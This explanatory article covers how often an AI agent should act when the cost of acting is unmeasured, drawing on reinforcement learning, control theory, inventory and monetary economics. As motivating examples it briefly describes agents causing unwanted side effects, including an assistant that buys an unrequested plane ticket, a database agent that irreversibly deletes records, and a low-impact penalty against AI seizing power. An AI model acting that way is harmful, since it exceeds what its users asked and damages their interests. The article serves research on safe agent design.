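# How often an AI agent should act when the costs of acting are hard to measure

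## What does it cost an agent to act, and why is the cost hard to measure?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Examples include programs that book travel for a user, trade shares or play a video game. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how well a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes, with little direct supervision.

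An agent has to decide how often to act as well as what to do. Its action rate is the number of times it intervenes in a given period rather than leaving things as they are. Acting too rarely lets problems grow, while acting too often wastes money, breaks things and closes off choices that someone may want later. If the cost of each action were known, the agent could calculate the best rate. Often the cost isn't known, and the agent never observes some of it.

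### Objectives, proxies and the choice to do nothing

An objective is the score by which an agent ranks its options. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, the score is a reward, a number given after each step. Training pushes the program towards behaviour that earns the largest total reward over time. Designers can write the objective by hand or let the system learn one from training data or human feedback, but a learned objective may differ from what they wanted. In both cases the score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the example of a recommender system that maximises the use of an app and may end up making its users addicted. They also warn against equating the reward with the trained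 agent's goal. Reward reinforces whatever computation earned it during training, so the agent's goal may differ from the reward.

The null action is the choice to do nothing. In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) argue for deciding whether to act separately from deciding which action to take. A standard reinforcement learning agent picks an action at every time step, so it has to learn in which situations doing nothing is best. When actions vary continuously, like the thrust of an engine, it has to search the whole range each time to find that zero is best. Their method instead uses two learned policies, one that proposes an action and another that either lets it through or substitutes the null action. The second policy allows the action if the expected future reward after acting now, minus the cost of the action, is greater than the expected future reward after waiting.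 This divides all possible situations into a region where the agent acts and a region where it doesn't. If the border between them is a single threshold, such as a tank falling below a quarter full, the policy is a trigger rule.

Usually, though, a designer decides how often an agent acts before it runs. Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, studied programs that play Atari video games. The games run at 60 frames a second and the standard program looks at every fifth frame, so it makes 12 decisions a second whether or not anything is happening on the screen. The researchers let the program hold an action for up to 40 frames and lowered its score for each new decision. The average rate fell to 3.6 decisions a second. In Pong, the program tended to make decisions more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often once the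 ball was on its way back.

With the same number of training decisions, these programs also beat the standard one on 75% of the 46 games. But they made fewer decisions per second, so the same number of decisions covered more play, which Orenstein and colleagues list as one possible reason for the higher scores.

In the game Breakout, the program's action rate halved during the first million decisions of training, because the program could not yet play and each decision had a cost but gained almost nothing. The rate climbed again as the program got better at hitting the ball. So the right action rate depends on how good the agent's actions are, as well as on what they cost.

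### Direct costs, harm to others and lost options

The cost of acting is everything lost because the agent acted, whether or not the agent's objective includes it. The unmeasured cost is the part that the objective leaves out or gets wrong. Different kinds of cost go unmeasured for different reasons.

Direct costs are what the action itself consumes: the fee on a trade, fuel, computing time, wear on a machine. Mguni and colleagues add a less obvious one, toxicity as a side effect of controlling bacteria. A trading fee is recorded as an exact amount, but wear is harder to measure. Each movement of a robot arm stresses the joint slightly, and when the part fails, nobody can tell which of a million movements was to blame. Computing time is easy to meter, but somebody else pays for it and the figure never enters the training signal.

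Orenstein and colleagues give the example of a solar panel that an agent turns to follow the sun. Recomputing the panel's position every instant uses some of the energy the panel gathers, and the owner cares about the power left over for the grid. If the reward is just the energy gathered, it omits this cost. The remedy is to subtract the compute cost from the reward at each step.

For the solar panel, both quantities are measured in units of energy, so one can be subtracted from the other. The Atari experiments had no common unit. For each game, the experimenters set the charge per decision to the average reward per time step that the standard program had earned. This made the trade-off interesting but did not reflect the price of electricity, and they say that a real application should base the charge on the actual trade-off. Even the kind of cost that is easiest to handle therefore needed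 a somewhat arbitrary conversion before an agent could use it.

Harm to people or things outside the objective is harder to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list in advance everything else in the room that the robot might damage, such as the electrical sockets and the walls. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives the rest a weight of zero, so the agent will accept a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

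Amodei and colleagues liken an agent's side effects to negative externalities, the economist's term for costs that fall on people who had no part in a transaction. These costs are hard to measure because the people who bear them are not the people who score the agent. If an automated mailing wastes one minute for each of ten thousand recipients, the total is about a working month, yet hardly any of them will complain and the sender's figures will look fine. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be negative on average, because an agent's surroundings already reflect human preferences to some degree and a disturbance is more likely to make them worse. This is a reason to assume that the unmeasured cost is above zero, but it doesn't help estimate the size.

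It is also hard to decide which effects to attribute to an agent. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that everything an agent does or fails to do physically changes the whole future a little. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for the other candidate as a result, and she wins. They would not count this as a large impact of the AI, since many other small things could have tipped such a close result. They think the changes that should count are those that someone could have predicted beforehand. That seems right, but it makes the cost of an action depend on a forecast, which may be poor.

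An action that nobody can undo also removes later options. One of the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues use for their tests contains a crate. The agent earns 1 for standing on the goal square and 0 anywhere else. It can push the crate into a corner, and after that no move will get it out. The reward is the same whether or not the crate is stuck, but once it is stuck, the agent can no longer do anything that needs the crate somewhere else.

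They put a value on this ability by supposing that the agent starts out with only a probability distribution over possible true objectives, and that at each step there is a fixed chance p that the designer reveals the real one. Until then, the best policy is the one that maximises, over the states it passes through, the quantity

(1 − p) × (expected reward of the state) + p × (expected best total reward attainable from that state once the true objective is known).

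Pushing the crate into the corner lowers the second term and does not change the first. The loss is hard to measure because the formula requires someone to list the objectives people might turn out to have and assign a probability to each. If nobody ever wants the crate moved, the loss is never observed.

A white paper by Shavit and colleagues gives an everyday example in which a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. A day earlier, fixing the mistake might have taken five minutes and caused some irritation, so the cost of the same action depended on when the user noticed it.

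Inaction also has a cost, the neglect cost, which is the loss from leaving a problem to grow. This loss can start immediately. Amodei and colleagues observe that a robot carrying a heavy box is hardly passive if it suddenly stops.

### Low impact and laziness

Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, came to this question by thinking about harm that a system's objective doesn't count. They imagined an extreme case, a machine powerful enough to reshape the world for a trivial goal. The Alignment Forum's entry on *low impact* uses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. They may continue because each extra bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full, which is reason enough to add it if the objective counts nothing else.

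*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012), a request for help posted on the forum LessWrong, proposed giving an AI a penalty alongside its goal, based on how far the expected future with the AI differs from the expected future without it. Limiting the AI this way would give people time to correct their errors. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013) worked through an example in which the AI scores 1 if it makes at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise, minus the penalty. The AI can do nothing, make a paperclip or two, or turn the universe into paperclips, and the penalty should make one or two paperclips the best choice. If the design failed, Armstrong expected the AI to do nothing, because an AI cleverer than planned would foresee more consequences of any action and so face a larger penalty for it.

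Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the general form as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R the impact and μ the weight on impact. They penalised every sort of impact because nobody can say ahead of time which impacts will be harmful. They also had no good way to choose μ.

In a short forum post, *Laziness in AI*, Henage (2022) observes that ordinary people rarely try to seize power, because it is hard work and they prefer comfort. He proposes making AI "lazy" too, by severely penalizing hard work. For instance, half of the AI's score could depend on keeping its work below some threshold for the next hour. This is a cruder and more intuitive idea than Armstrong's, which penalizes change in the world rather than effort.

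### No limit, a price or a budget

Under unconstrained optimisation, the agent does whatever scores highest on its objective, with no separate penalty for acting and no limit on how often it acts. It acts whenever it expects any improvement from acting. This is fine if the objective includes every cost.

An action price is a charge subtracted from the agent's score each time it acts. Mguni and colleagues formalise the score as the total over time of reward minus cost, where the cost is zero for the null action and positive for every other action. The cost might be a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the size of the action. The charge per decision in the Atari experiments was also an action price. The agent can still act any number of times, as long as each action is worth the charge.

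An action budget is a fixed limit on how many actions an agent may take in a period or a task. Mguni and colleagues also study this case, with an agent that may act at most k times. Acting doesn't lower the agent's score, but each action leaves fewer for later, so the agent has to save some for when they will matter most. Shavit and colleagues describe a looser limit called a time-out, in which an agent stops periodically until a human reviews its work and authorises it to continue.

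The low-impact proposals also use either a penalty or a cap, but apply it to the agent's effects on the world instead of its number of actions. Armstrong's proposal penalizes change in the world, and Amodei and colleagues also suggest a limited "budget" of impact. Whether a limit should count actions or their effects is a separate dispute. All of these schemes require somebody to choose the size of the penalty or cap, and the sensible choice depends on a cost that may never have been measured.

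### A shared database

Suppose a company has an agent that tidies the customer database used by its sales, billing and support staff. On each pass, the agent merges entries that look like duplicates, reformats addresses and deletes records that look unused. It is sometimes wrong about which entries are duplicates or unused. A support worker may have attached a complaint to a supposed duplicate, and billing may have relied on the old address format. Each pass also takes computing time, and occasionally the agent deletes a record that no backup can restore. Suppose the true cost of a pass, including all these losses, is c = 4, in whatever units the company uses for losses. The agent's objective includes only the disorder in the database, not this cost.

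Disorder grows between passes. If it grows at a steady rate and the passes are evenly spaced, doubling the number of passes halves the average amount of disorder, so the neglect cost for a week with n passes is a/n. Let a = 100, which is what disorder costs the company in a week with a single pass. The total weekly loss is then

L(n) = cn + a/n = 4n + 100/n.

The formula is a simplification, since it treats every pass as equally harmful, but it has the right shape. With one pass a week, the loss is 4 from the pass and 100 from neglect, for a total of 104. With 25 passes a week, the loss is 100 from the passes and 4 from neglect, so the total is the same. Any rate between those two gives a lower total. The agent, however, records only the loss from neglect, which is 100 in the first case and 4 in the second, and would fall slightly further with a twenty-sixth pass.

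## How often should an agent act when the cost is known?

Suppose the company now tells its database agent that each pass costs 4. The agent can then look for the number of passes that makes the whole weekly loss, L(n) = cn + a/n, as small as possible. One more pass adds c to the loss and takes about a/n² off the neglect cost. At low rates the saving is larger than c, so another pass is worth making, and at high rates it is smaller. The best rate is the one at which c = a/n², which gives

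n* = √(a/c).

With a = 100 and c = 4, that is 5 passes a week. The passes cost 20 and neglect costs 20, so the company loses 40 a week, compared with 104 at either 1 pass or 25 passes.

### The square-root rule

The two costs are equal at the best rate because making 1% more passes raises the cost of the passes by 1% and lowers the neglect cost by about 1%. The agent should therefore slow down when the passes cost more than the neglect, and speed up when they cost less. A company can use this to check an agent that is already running without calculating the best rate. If it loses 60 a week to passes and about 7 to disorder, the agent is running far too often. The check assumes that doubling the number of passes halves the neglect cost. If doubling them cut the neglect cost to a quarter instead, the passes would cost twice as much as the neglect at the best rate.

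Because of the square root, the best rate changes slowly with the cost. If a pass cost 16 instead of 4, the best rate would only halve, to 2.5 a week, and the weekly loss would double to 80. At c = 0.04 the best rate is 50 passes a week, and it grows without limit as c approaches zero. An agent whose objective leaves out the cost in effect treats c as zero, so only the speed of its computer limits how often it acts. Near the best rate the loss hardly changes (41 at four passes, 40.7 at six), so a small error in c adds little to the loss.

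Ford W. Harris, an American engineer, published a version of this formula in *How Many Parts to Make at Once* (1913). Setting up a machine for a batch of parts has a fixed cost S, and parts made in larger batches spend longer in storage. If a factory uses D parts a year and storing one part for a year costs H, then with n batches a year the average stock is D/(2n) parts. The yearly cost is Sn + HD/(2n), which is L(n) with c = S and a = HD/2. The economists William Baumol (1952) and James Tobin (1956) applied the same reasoning to cash. Each trip to the bank takes time or incurs a fee, while money in a wallet earns no interest, so someone who spends at a steady rate should make more trips when interest rates rise and fewer when fees rise.

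A similar square root appears in the study of animals. In *Tonic Dopamine* (2007), Yael Niv, Nathaniel Daw, Daphna Joel and Peter Dayan modelled how vigorously a rat works for food. The rat chooses what to do and how long, τ, to spend doing it. Hurrying takes effort, which they set at C/τ, so doing the same thing in half the time takes twice the effort. Taking longer delays every later reward, which loses the rat τR, where R is the average reward per second. The best time is τ = √(C/R). A rat should therefore do everything faster when rewards are plentiful, because each second of delay loses it more. Niv and colleagues suggested that the background level of the brain chemical dopamine signals R. The neglect cost in their model is the reward the rat could have been earning, and an agent with other work waiting has the same kind of neglect cost.

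### A timetable or a trigger

Harris's factory uses parts at a steady rate, so evenly spaced batches are right, but many problems grow irregularly. Suppose each pass also corrects a mismatch between the number of active customers in the billing records and the number in the sales records. New customers and cancellations reach the two sets of records at different times, so the gap between them, x, rises and falls at random. Each pass costs c and resets the gap to zero, after which its variance grows by s² a week. A gap of x costs hx² a week, so doubling the gap quadruples its weekly cost.

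If the agent makes passes on a fixed timetable, one every T weeks, the expected value of x² rises steadily from 0 to s²T between passes, so its average over time is s²T/2. The neglect cost is therefore hs²T/2 a week. Since n = 1/T, this equals a/n, as before, with a = hs²/2. Setting hs² = 200 gives the same figures as earlier, 5 passes a week and a loss of 40.

A trigger rule instead makes a pass whenever the gap reaches some size b in either direction. The gap takes b²/s² weeks on average to get there, so the action rate is s²/b². The neglect cost takes slightly more work. Let F(x) be the total of x² that the agent should expect to build up before the next pass, starting from a gap of x. Over a short time, random movement changes F at an average rate of ½s²F″(x), and this has to offset the x² that has just been added to the running total. So ½s²F″(x) = −x², with F = 0 at the threshold, where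 a pass happens at once. The solution is

F(x) = (b⁴ − x⁴)/(6s²).

Starting from zero, the total is b⁴/(6s²). Dividing by the average wait, b²/s², gives an average x² of b²/6. The weekly loss is then

J(b) = hb²/6 + cs²/b².

The first term is the neglect cost and the second is the cost of the passes. As b² grows, one rises in proportion and the other falls in inverse proportion, so the best threshold is again where they are equal:

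b⁴ = 6s²c/h.

At this threshold, the agent acts at a rate of s√(h/(6c)). As before, the rate is inversely proportional to the square root of c. It is also proportional to s, so an agent in a more erratic world should act more often.

For a fair comparison, the trigger and the timetable should have the same average rate, which means setting T = b²/s². The timetable's neglect cost is then hb²/2 and the trigger's is hb²/6, one third as much. The timetable makes some passes when the gap is tiny and sometimes leaves a large gap until the next scheduled pass. Those large gaps, which the trigger never allows, add disproportionately to the neglect cost because it depends on the square of the gap.

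| Rule | Passes a week | Cost of passes | Neglect cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable at its best rate | 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Trigger at the same rate | 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Trigger at its best rate | 2.9 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 23.1 |

When an agent acts can matter as much as how often it acts. Switching from the timetable to the trigger at the same rate saves 13.3 a week. An agent on a timetable would lose that much by running 11 passes a week instead of its best rate of 5. Using the trigger also lowers the agent's best rate by about two fifths.

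Control engineers, who design systems that hold a temperature or a speed steady, call this comparison event-based versus periodic sampling. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Bernhardsson and Åström (1999) found the reduction of two thirds for an integrator, a system in which random disturbances add up, like the gap between the two sets of records. In the abstract of a later paper, *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002), they claim better performance only "for some simple systems". According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later work proved that a threshold is the best rule for this kind of random drift when the average sampling rate is limited and the observer relies on the last reading until a new one arrives.

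The factor of three is also the most that a trigger can gain in this family of problems. In *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control*, Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2017) analyzed the case where several quantities drift at once and each action resets them all. With d quantities, a timetable has between 1 + 2/d and 3 times the neglect cost of the best trigger. The lower figure applies when all the quantities are equally noisy and equally important. It is 2 with two quantities but only 1.2 with ten, because the total of many independent gaps grows almost steadily, so a trigger goes off at almost regular intervals. If the database had ten such mismatches, a trigger on all of them together would cut the neglect cost by only about a sixth.

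In that setting, too, the neglect cost at the optimum equals the cost of acting. The threshold becomes a boundary in several dimensions, usually further out in directions where noise is strong and closer in where a deviation is costly. For systems whose variables also affect one another, Thelander Andrén and colleagues had no formula, so they computed the boundary numerically for two variables. Their method's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

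All of this assumes that measuring the gap has no cost. The trigger can respond to the gap only if something measures it constantly, and measuring may have a cost, as it did for the Atari programs of Orenstein and colleagues, where each new decision had a cost.

### Learning the moments by trial and error

To use these formulas, the agent needs to know h and s as well as c. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings doesn't know h or s and may face a problem with no formula at all, so it has to learn from experience when to act. The two-policy method of Mguni and colleagues, called LICRA (Learnable Impulse Control Reinforcement Algorithm), does this. Mathematicians use "impulse control" for problems, such as the simple case of the database trigger, in which an agent intervenes at separate moments, at a cost each time, and otherwise lets the system run.

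At each time step, the acting policy proposes an action, and the switching policy decides whether the program carries it out at a cost or waits at no cost. The acting policy learns only from the steps on which it acted, so it doesn't have to learn good actions for situations in which the program should do nothing. The switching policy learns from every step.

Behind this is an equation for V(s), the total future reward that the agent can expect from state s. It is the larger of two quantities:

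value of acting = reward now − cost of the action + γ × (expected V of the next state, after acting)

value of waiting = reward now + γ × (expected V of the next state, after doing nothing)

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent acts when the first quantity is larger. It doesn't know V at first, but it can start with any guess, put that into the right-hand sides and use the result as its next guess. Mguni and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the true values. They extend the proof to an agent that learns from samples and to one that approximates V with a weighted sum of fixed features. The neural networks in their main experiments have no such guarantee.

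They also illustrate the rule with a small example. An agent starts in one corner of a six-by-six grid and earns a reward for reaching the opposite corner. Any move costs 1, whatever its length. Near the start, a wind pushes the agent diagonally by one square at each step. The best policy is to do nothing for two steps while the wind carries the agent at no cost, then cover the remaining distance in a single move.

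When the agent may act at most k times, the method adds a counter of remaining actions to what the agent observes. The counter starts at k and falls by one with each action, and if it goes below zero, a large penalty replaces the reward. The agent can then be more selective with one action left than with ten. In the drifting-gap problem, a cap likewise makes the best threshold b depend on how many actions remain, whereas with a penalty for each action and no end date, the best b never changes. *Adaptive sampling for linear state estimation* (2009) covers random drift over a fixed period with a fixed number of samples, where the sampler sets a new threshold after every sample. A cap therefore gives the agent more to keep track of than a penalty for each action does, though this doesn't show which limit is better.

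In the main experiments, each action had a known cost in three simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad, and each engine firing costs 5. In Highway, a car has to keep up a reasonable speed without hitting others, and the cost of speeding up or braking is a fixed amount plus the square of the car's acceleration. The third task is a version of Merton's portfolio problem, a standard exercise in finance. An investor has 75 chances to move a tenth of one holding between a risky asset and a safe one, and pays a fee of 1 for each move. The experiments compared LICRA with PPO and SAC, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. One version of LICRA used PPO for both its switching and acting policies, and the other used SAC for switching and PPO for acting.

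| Average final score | LICRA (PPO) | PPO alone | LICRA (SAC and PPO) | SAC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 58.84 | 49.77 | 98.03 | 61.20 |
| Highway | 2.63 | 0.24 | 1.75 | 0.37 |
| Merton portfolio | 26.40 | 19.60 | not given | not given |

LICRA beat the corresponding standard program every time, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. In Lunar Lander, its PPO version scored slightly below plain SAC, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered about as much as a separate decision on whether to act. Mguni and colleagues also ran Lunar Lander with no cost for acting, and LICRA's SAC version still learned fastest and scored highest. Some of its advantage must therefore come from deciding whether to act separately from how to act. The wide gap in Highway is based on five training runs. Mguni and colleagues attribute it partly to LICRA being able to choose zero acceleration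 easily, while the other programs incurred the fixed cost at every step.

Another of their tests is more directly about timing. A car drives down a single lane through three zones, each with a larger penalty for going too slowly than the last. As the experimenters raised the fixed cost of accelerating, the car let its speed drop where the penalty was small and kept it up in the zone with the largest penalty, where accelerating was worth most.

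The method for at most k actions was largely untested. The only experiment with a budget limited fuel rather than the number of actions. The car used fuel in proportion to how hard it accelerated or braked, so many gentle actions could use as little fuel as a single violent one. Most of the comparison programs learned nothing on this task. A standard method for learning under constraints matched LICRA in some runs but was slower and less reliable.

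In LICRA, the agent observes the state at every step without charge. In a greenhouse or a hospital, observing can cost more than acting, because someone has to inspect the crop or examine the patient. In *When to Sense and Control?*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) treat a measurement and a change of action as a single event, an interaction. At each interaction, the agent observes the state and chooses both an action and how long to continue it. It doesn't observe the state again until that time ends. They study this method, TaCoS (Time-adaptive Control and Sensing), in two settings, one with a charge for each interaction and one with a fixed number of interactions, K.

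An agent like this can't wait for a trigger, so it has to schedule its next interaction in advance. Choosing a new wait each time wouldn't help with the mismatch between billing and sales. The gap is zero after every pass, so the best wait is always the same and the agent ends up on a fixed schedule. TaCoS helps when the state at one interaction indicates how soon the next will be needed.

Swinging up a pendulum is a task of this kind. With a penalty of 0.1 per interaction, the number of interactions fell from 200 to 24. The agent pushed as hard as it could for long stretches on the way up, then checked and corrected more often at the top, where the pendulum can easily topple. It could still swing the pendulum up when limited to K = 5 interactions. Treven and colleagues also compared letting the agent choose when to use its K interactions with spacing them evenly over time. Choosing the times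 worked much better, especially when K was small. The advantage was particularly clear in a simulated greenhouse and in bringing the pendulum to rest at the bottom, where the system needs little attention once it has settled.

Raising the charge reduced the number of interactions and generally lowered the reward slightly, though in the greenhouse it eliminated most interactions without affecting performance. More random disturbance generally led to more interactions, as the formulas for the drifting gap predict. Treven and colleagues expect an agent with neither a charge nor a limit to interact as often as the system physically allows, like the database agent whose objective leaves out c.

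Their results give another reason to act less often. When they shortened the minimum time between actions, the performance of standard SAC dropped sharply, even though an agent with more chances to act can always ignore the extra ones. TaCoS continued to perform well. Lack of experience doesn't explain SAC's drop, because they gave it more time on each task to collect data. At very high rates, each action makes little difference by itself, so a learner may struggle to tell which ones helped. Limiting how often it acts could therefore be useful even if every action were free.

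### Learning how long to plan

An agent that plans before it acts faces the same trade-off when deciding how long to plan. More planning usually leads to a better action, but it takes time or computing power. Most systems fix in advance how much computation an agent may use on a decision. This planning budget is separate from an action budget.

Using the same planning budget for every task is wasteful. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) describes a procedure that finds a smaller budget for each combination of a learned model and a task. Across 16 combinations, these budgets averaged 30% of the full budget and ranged from 3.3% to 80%. One model needed 13.3% on a task called Cube and 80% on another called Reacher. In 14 of the 16 cases, performance was at most 2 percentage points below that of full planning, and the largest loss was 6 points. Within a task, the budget stays the same for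 every decision.

In *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026), an agent tries to reach a goal in as little time as possible. It repeatedly chooses between reacting, which means taking one step on the advice of a trained network, and planning k steps ahead and then carrying them all out. Each step takes 1 unit of time, and planning takes an extra αk. If α is 0.5, a ten-step plan takes 15 units, so planning saves time only if reacting would take more than 15 steps to get equally far. To decide, the agent consults several copies of the reactive network and measures how uncertain their combined advice is. High uncertainty suggests that the situation is unlike anything in their training and that a plan may be worth the time. The agent reached its goals faster than agents that always reacted or always planned. As the reactive network improved during training, the agent planned less and eventually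 almost stopped. By contrast, the Atari program made decisions more often as it got better at Breakout.

In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) compared learned planning budgets with fixed ones in games that don't wait for the player. In their versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, a search program spends one to four frames examining possible continuations. A fast network plays until the last of these frames, when the search delivers its move. A small additional network, the gate, decides each time how many frames to spend. The search gets the same computing power per frame whatever the gate decides, so the scores depend on how the agent divides up its thinking, not on the total amount.

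The gate beat the best fixed budget in all three games. In Tetris, it scored 45.6 against 27.6. The gains were smaller in Pac-Man (2370 against 2149) and Snake (16.54 against 14.91), about a tenth in each. Where Muppidi and colleagues also tested randomly chosen budgets, the agent did worse than with any fixed budget, so varying the amount of planning does not help by itself. The gate had learned when delay did little harm and when planning was useful. In Pac-Man, it reacted at once when a ghost was close and planned furthest ahead when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it dropped pieces quickly when the board was almost empty and planned longer when the board was crowded and a bad placement would do harm.

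They also tested two board games, Hex and Go, in which the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but that player's clock runs down. The gate's expected score was 0.58 in Hex, compared with 0.43 for the best fixed budget, and 0.59 in Go, compared with 0.51. With little time on the clock, the gate mostly chose the shortest search, and with plenty of time it spread its choices more evenly. A limited clock works much like a limited number of actions here, because thinking now leaves less time for later moves.

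In nearly all of this work, the agent is given the cost. The formulas take c as given, Mguni and colleagues subtract it from the reward, Treven and colleagues choose the charge themselves, and Labiosa and Hanna set α. The work by Muppidi and colleagues is a partial exception, because the gate isn't given the cost of a frame of thinking. But the ghosts keep moving during that thinking, and any harm from the delay shows up in the score, so the gate can learn the cost from the results of its training games. The company's database agent has no such feedback, and its score goes up when it merges two records and a support worker's complaint disappears.

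## What goes wrong when the cost is mismeasured or uncertain?

Suppose the company finds out about the lost complaints and tries to put a figure on what each pass costs. The true cost is c, but the company's figure is k times that. An agent that follows the square-root rule with the wrong figure makes n*/√k passes a week, where n* is the best rate. Putting that rate into the weekly loss, L(n) = cn + a/n, gives

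loss = ½(√k + 1/√k) × the smallest possible loss.

For the database, with c = 4 and a = 100, the smallest possible loss is 40 a week.

| Cost in the agent's objective | Passes a week | Weekly loss | Multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 42.4 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 202 | 5.05 |
| None, with at most 100 passes | 100 | 401 | 10.03 |

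### Wrong figures and missing ones

Moderate errors in measuring the cost add little to the company's losses. If the agent's objective includes only half the true cost, the agent makes about two passes too many, but those passes also clear up some disorder, so the company loses only 2.4 a week more than the minimum. Leaving the cost out entirely leads to much larger losses. An agent whose computer can manage 100 passes a week will make all 100, so the company loses ten times the minimum, and a faster computer would increase the loss.

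A rough figure is therefore much better than none. Suppose the company can measure the computing time for a pass, which costs 1, but doesn't know the size of the remaining harm, which is 3. Entering the computing time alone would reduce the loss from 401 to 50. A perfect estimate of the rest would reduce it by only another 10.

Under the formula, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor add the same loss. A figure of 16, four times the true cost, also gives a loss of 50, because the agent makes only 2.5 passes a week and lets disorder build up. But extreme underestimates are easier to make by accident, because forgetting a cost sets it at zero and no similar oversight sets it at infinity. An error of a fixed amount also adds more to the loss when the estimate is too low. A figure of 1, which is 3 too low, adds 25%, while a figure of 7, which is 3 too high, adds 4%.

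Inventory managers call Harris's formula for batches of parts the economic order quantity, or EOQ. *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates* reports that the sensitivity of the cost grows only as the fourth root of the uncertainty in the model's parameters. The database example shows where a fourth root could come from. If the company knows only that a pass costs between 0.4 and 40, a hundredfold range, the safest guess is 4, which is wrong by at most a factor of 10, the square root of 100. The loss formula then takes another square root, so the company loses at most ½(√10 + 1/√10) = 1.74 times the minimum. *On Properties of Stochastic Inventory Systems* reports that the cost is even less sensitive to the order quantity when demand is random rather than steady.

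A trigger rule gives no extra protection against a mismeasured cost. For the drifting gap between the billing and sales records, the loss rises by the same factor, ½(√k + 1/√k). If the objective omits the cost, the best threshold falls to zero and the agent makes a pass at the slightest mismatch.

### An uncertain cost with a known average

The company may know that it doesn't know the cost. Suppose a pass costs 1 with a probability of 90% and 31 with a probability of 10%, perhaps because nobody has checked whether billing relies on the old address format. The average is 4. The expected weekly loss at n passes is

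0.9 × (n + 100/n) + 0.1 × (31n + 100/n) = 4n + 100/n,

which is the same as if the cost were certainly 4. The best rate is still 5 passes a week. Because the loss is linear in the cost, only the average matters, however wide the spread. The most likely cost is a poor guide, since an agent that assumed a cost of 1 would make 10 passes a week and lose 50 on average.

Economists call this kind of result certainty equivalence. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, traces it to Simon (1956) and Theil (1958). In their version, a policymaker can act as if there were no uncertainty about future disturbances. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, lists the usual conditions: the loss grows with the square of each deviation from target, the economy is linear, the policymaker knows its structure, and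 the disturbances simply add to the outcome. The drifting gap did not meet these conditions because each pass had a fixed cost, and its best threshold changed with the amount of noise.

Even when uncertainty doesn't affect the choice, removing it can be valuable. If the company learned the cost before setting the rate, it would allow 10 passes a week if the cost were 1, for a loss of 20, and about 1.8 if the cost were 31, for a loss of 111. The average loss would be 29 instead of 40, so an afternoon spent asking the billing department could save the company 11 a week.

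### An uncertain effect

Sometimes the agent doesn't know how much its action will do. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, showed that this does change the best action. Imagine that a room is 10 degrees too cold and an agent has to choose a heater setting, x. Each unit of the setting warms the room by an uncertain amount with mean m and variance v. If the gap is g degrees and the loss is the square of whatever gap remains, the expected loss is

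(g − mx)² + vx².

The first term is the squared average error, and the second is the spread that the agent itself creates by turning up the heater. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

x = mg/(m² + v).

With no uncertainty, the best setting is g/m, which closes the gap. With m = 1 and v = 0.25, the best setting is 8 instead of 10. If v = 1, it is 5, and trying to close the whole gap would be no better on average than leaving the heater off, since both give an expected loss of 100. Uncertainty about the room's temperature does not change the best setting if it is unrelated to the heater's power. The agent then uses its average estimate of g, as certainty equivalence implies.

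The economist Alan Blinder summarised Brainard's advice in 1995 by saying that central bankers should work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty, "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that Blinder thought the principle extremely wise but admitted it wasn't robust.

Brainard's result is about how large an action should be, but taking smaller actions can mean taking more of them. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the problem over time and finds that gradual adjustment is best. In the heater example with v = 0.25, suppose the agent can measure the room again after each adjustment and the heater's power varies independently each time. The expected squared gap then falls from 100 to 20 after one adjustment and to 4 after two. The agent should make several careful adjustments if each has a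 low cost, but if each has a large fixed cost, it may have to stop after one and accept an expected squared gap of 20.

Other kinds of uncertainty are a reason to do more, such as when the heater tends to be stronger on colder days. In general, the best setting is (mg + q)/(m² + v), where g is now the average gap and q is the covariance between the gap and the heater's power. A large enough positive q raises the best setting above g/m.

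A more important exception is uncertainty about how a problem will develop if nobody deals with it. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank may need to respond more aggressively when it doesn't know how persistent inflation is, because a strong response reduces the uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the other parameters of his model made the best response weaker, as in Brainard's model. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the finding about persistence to Craine (1979).

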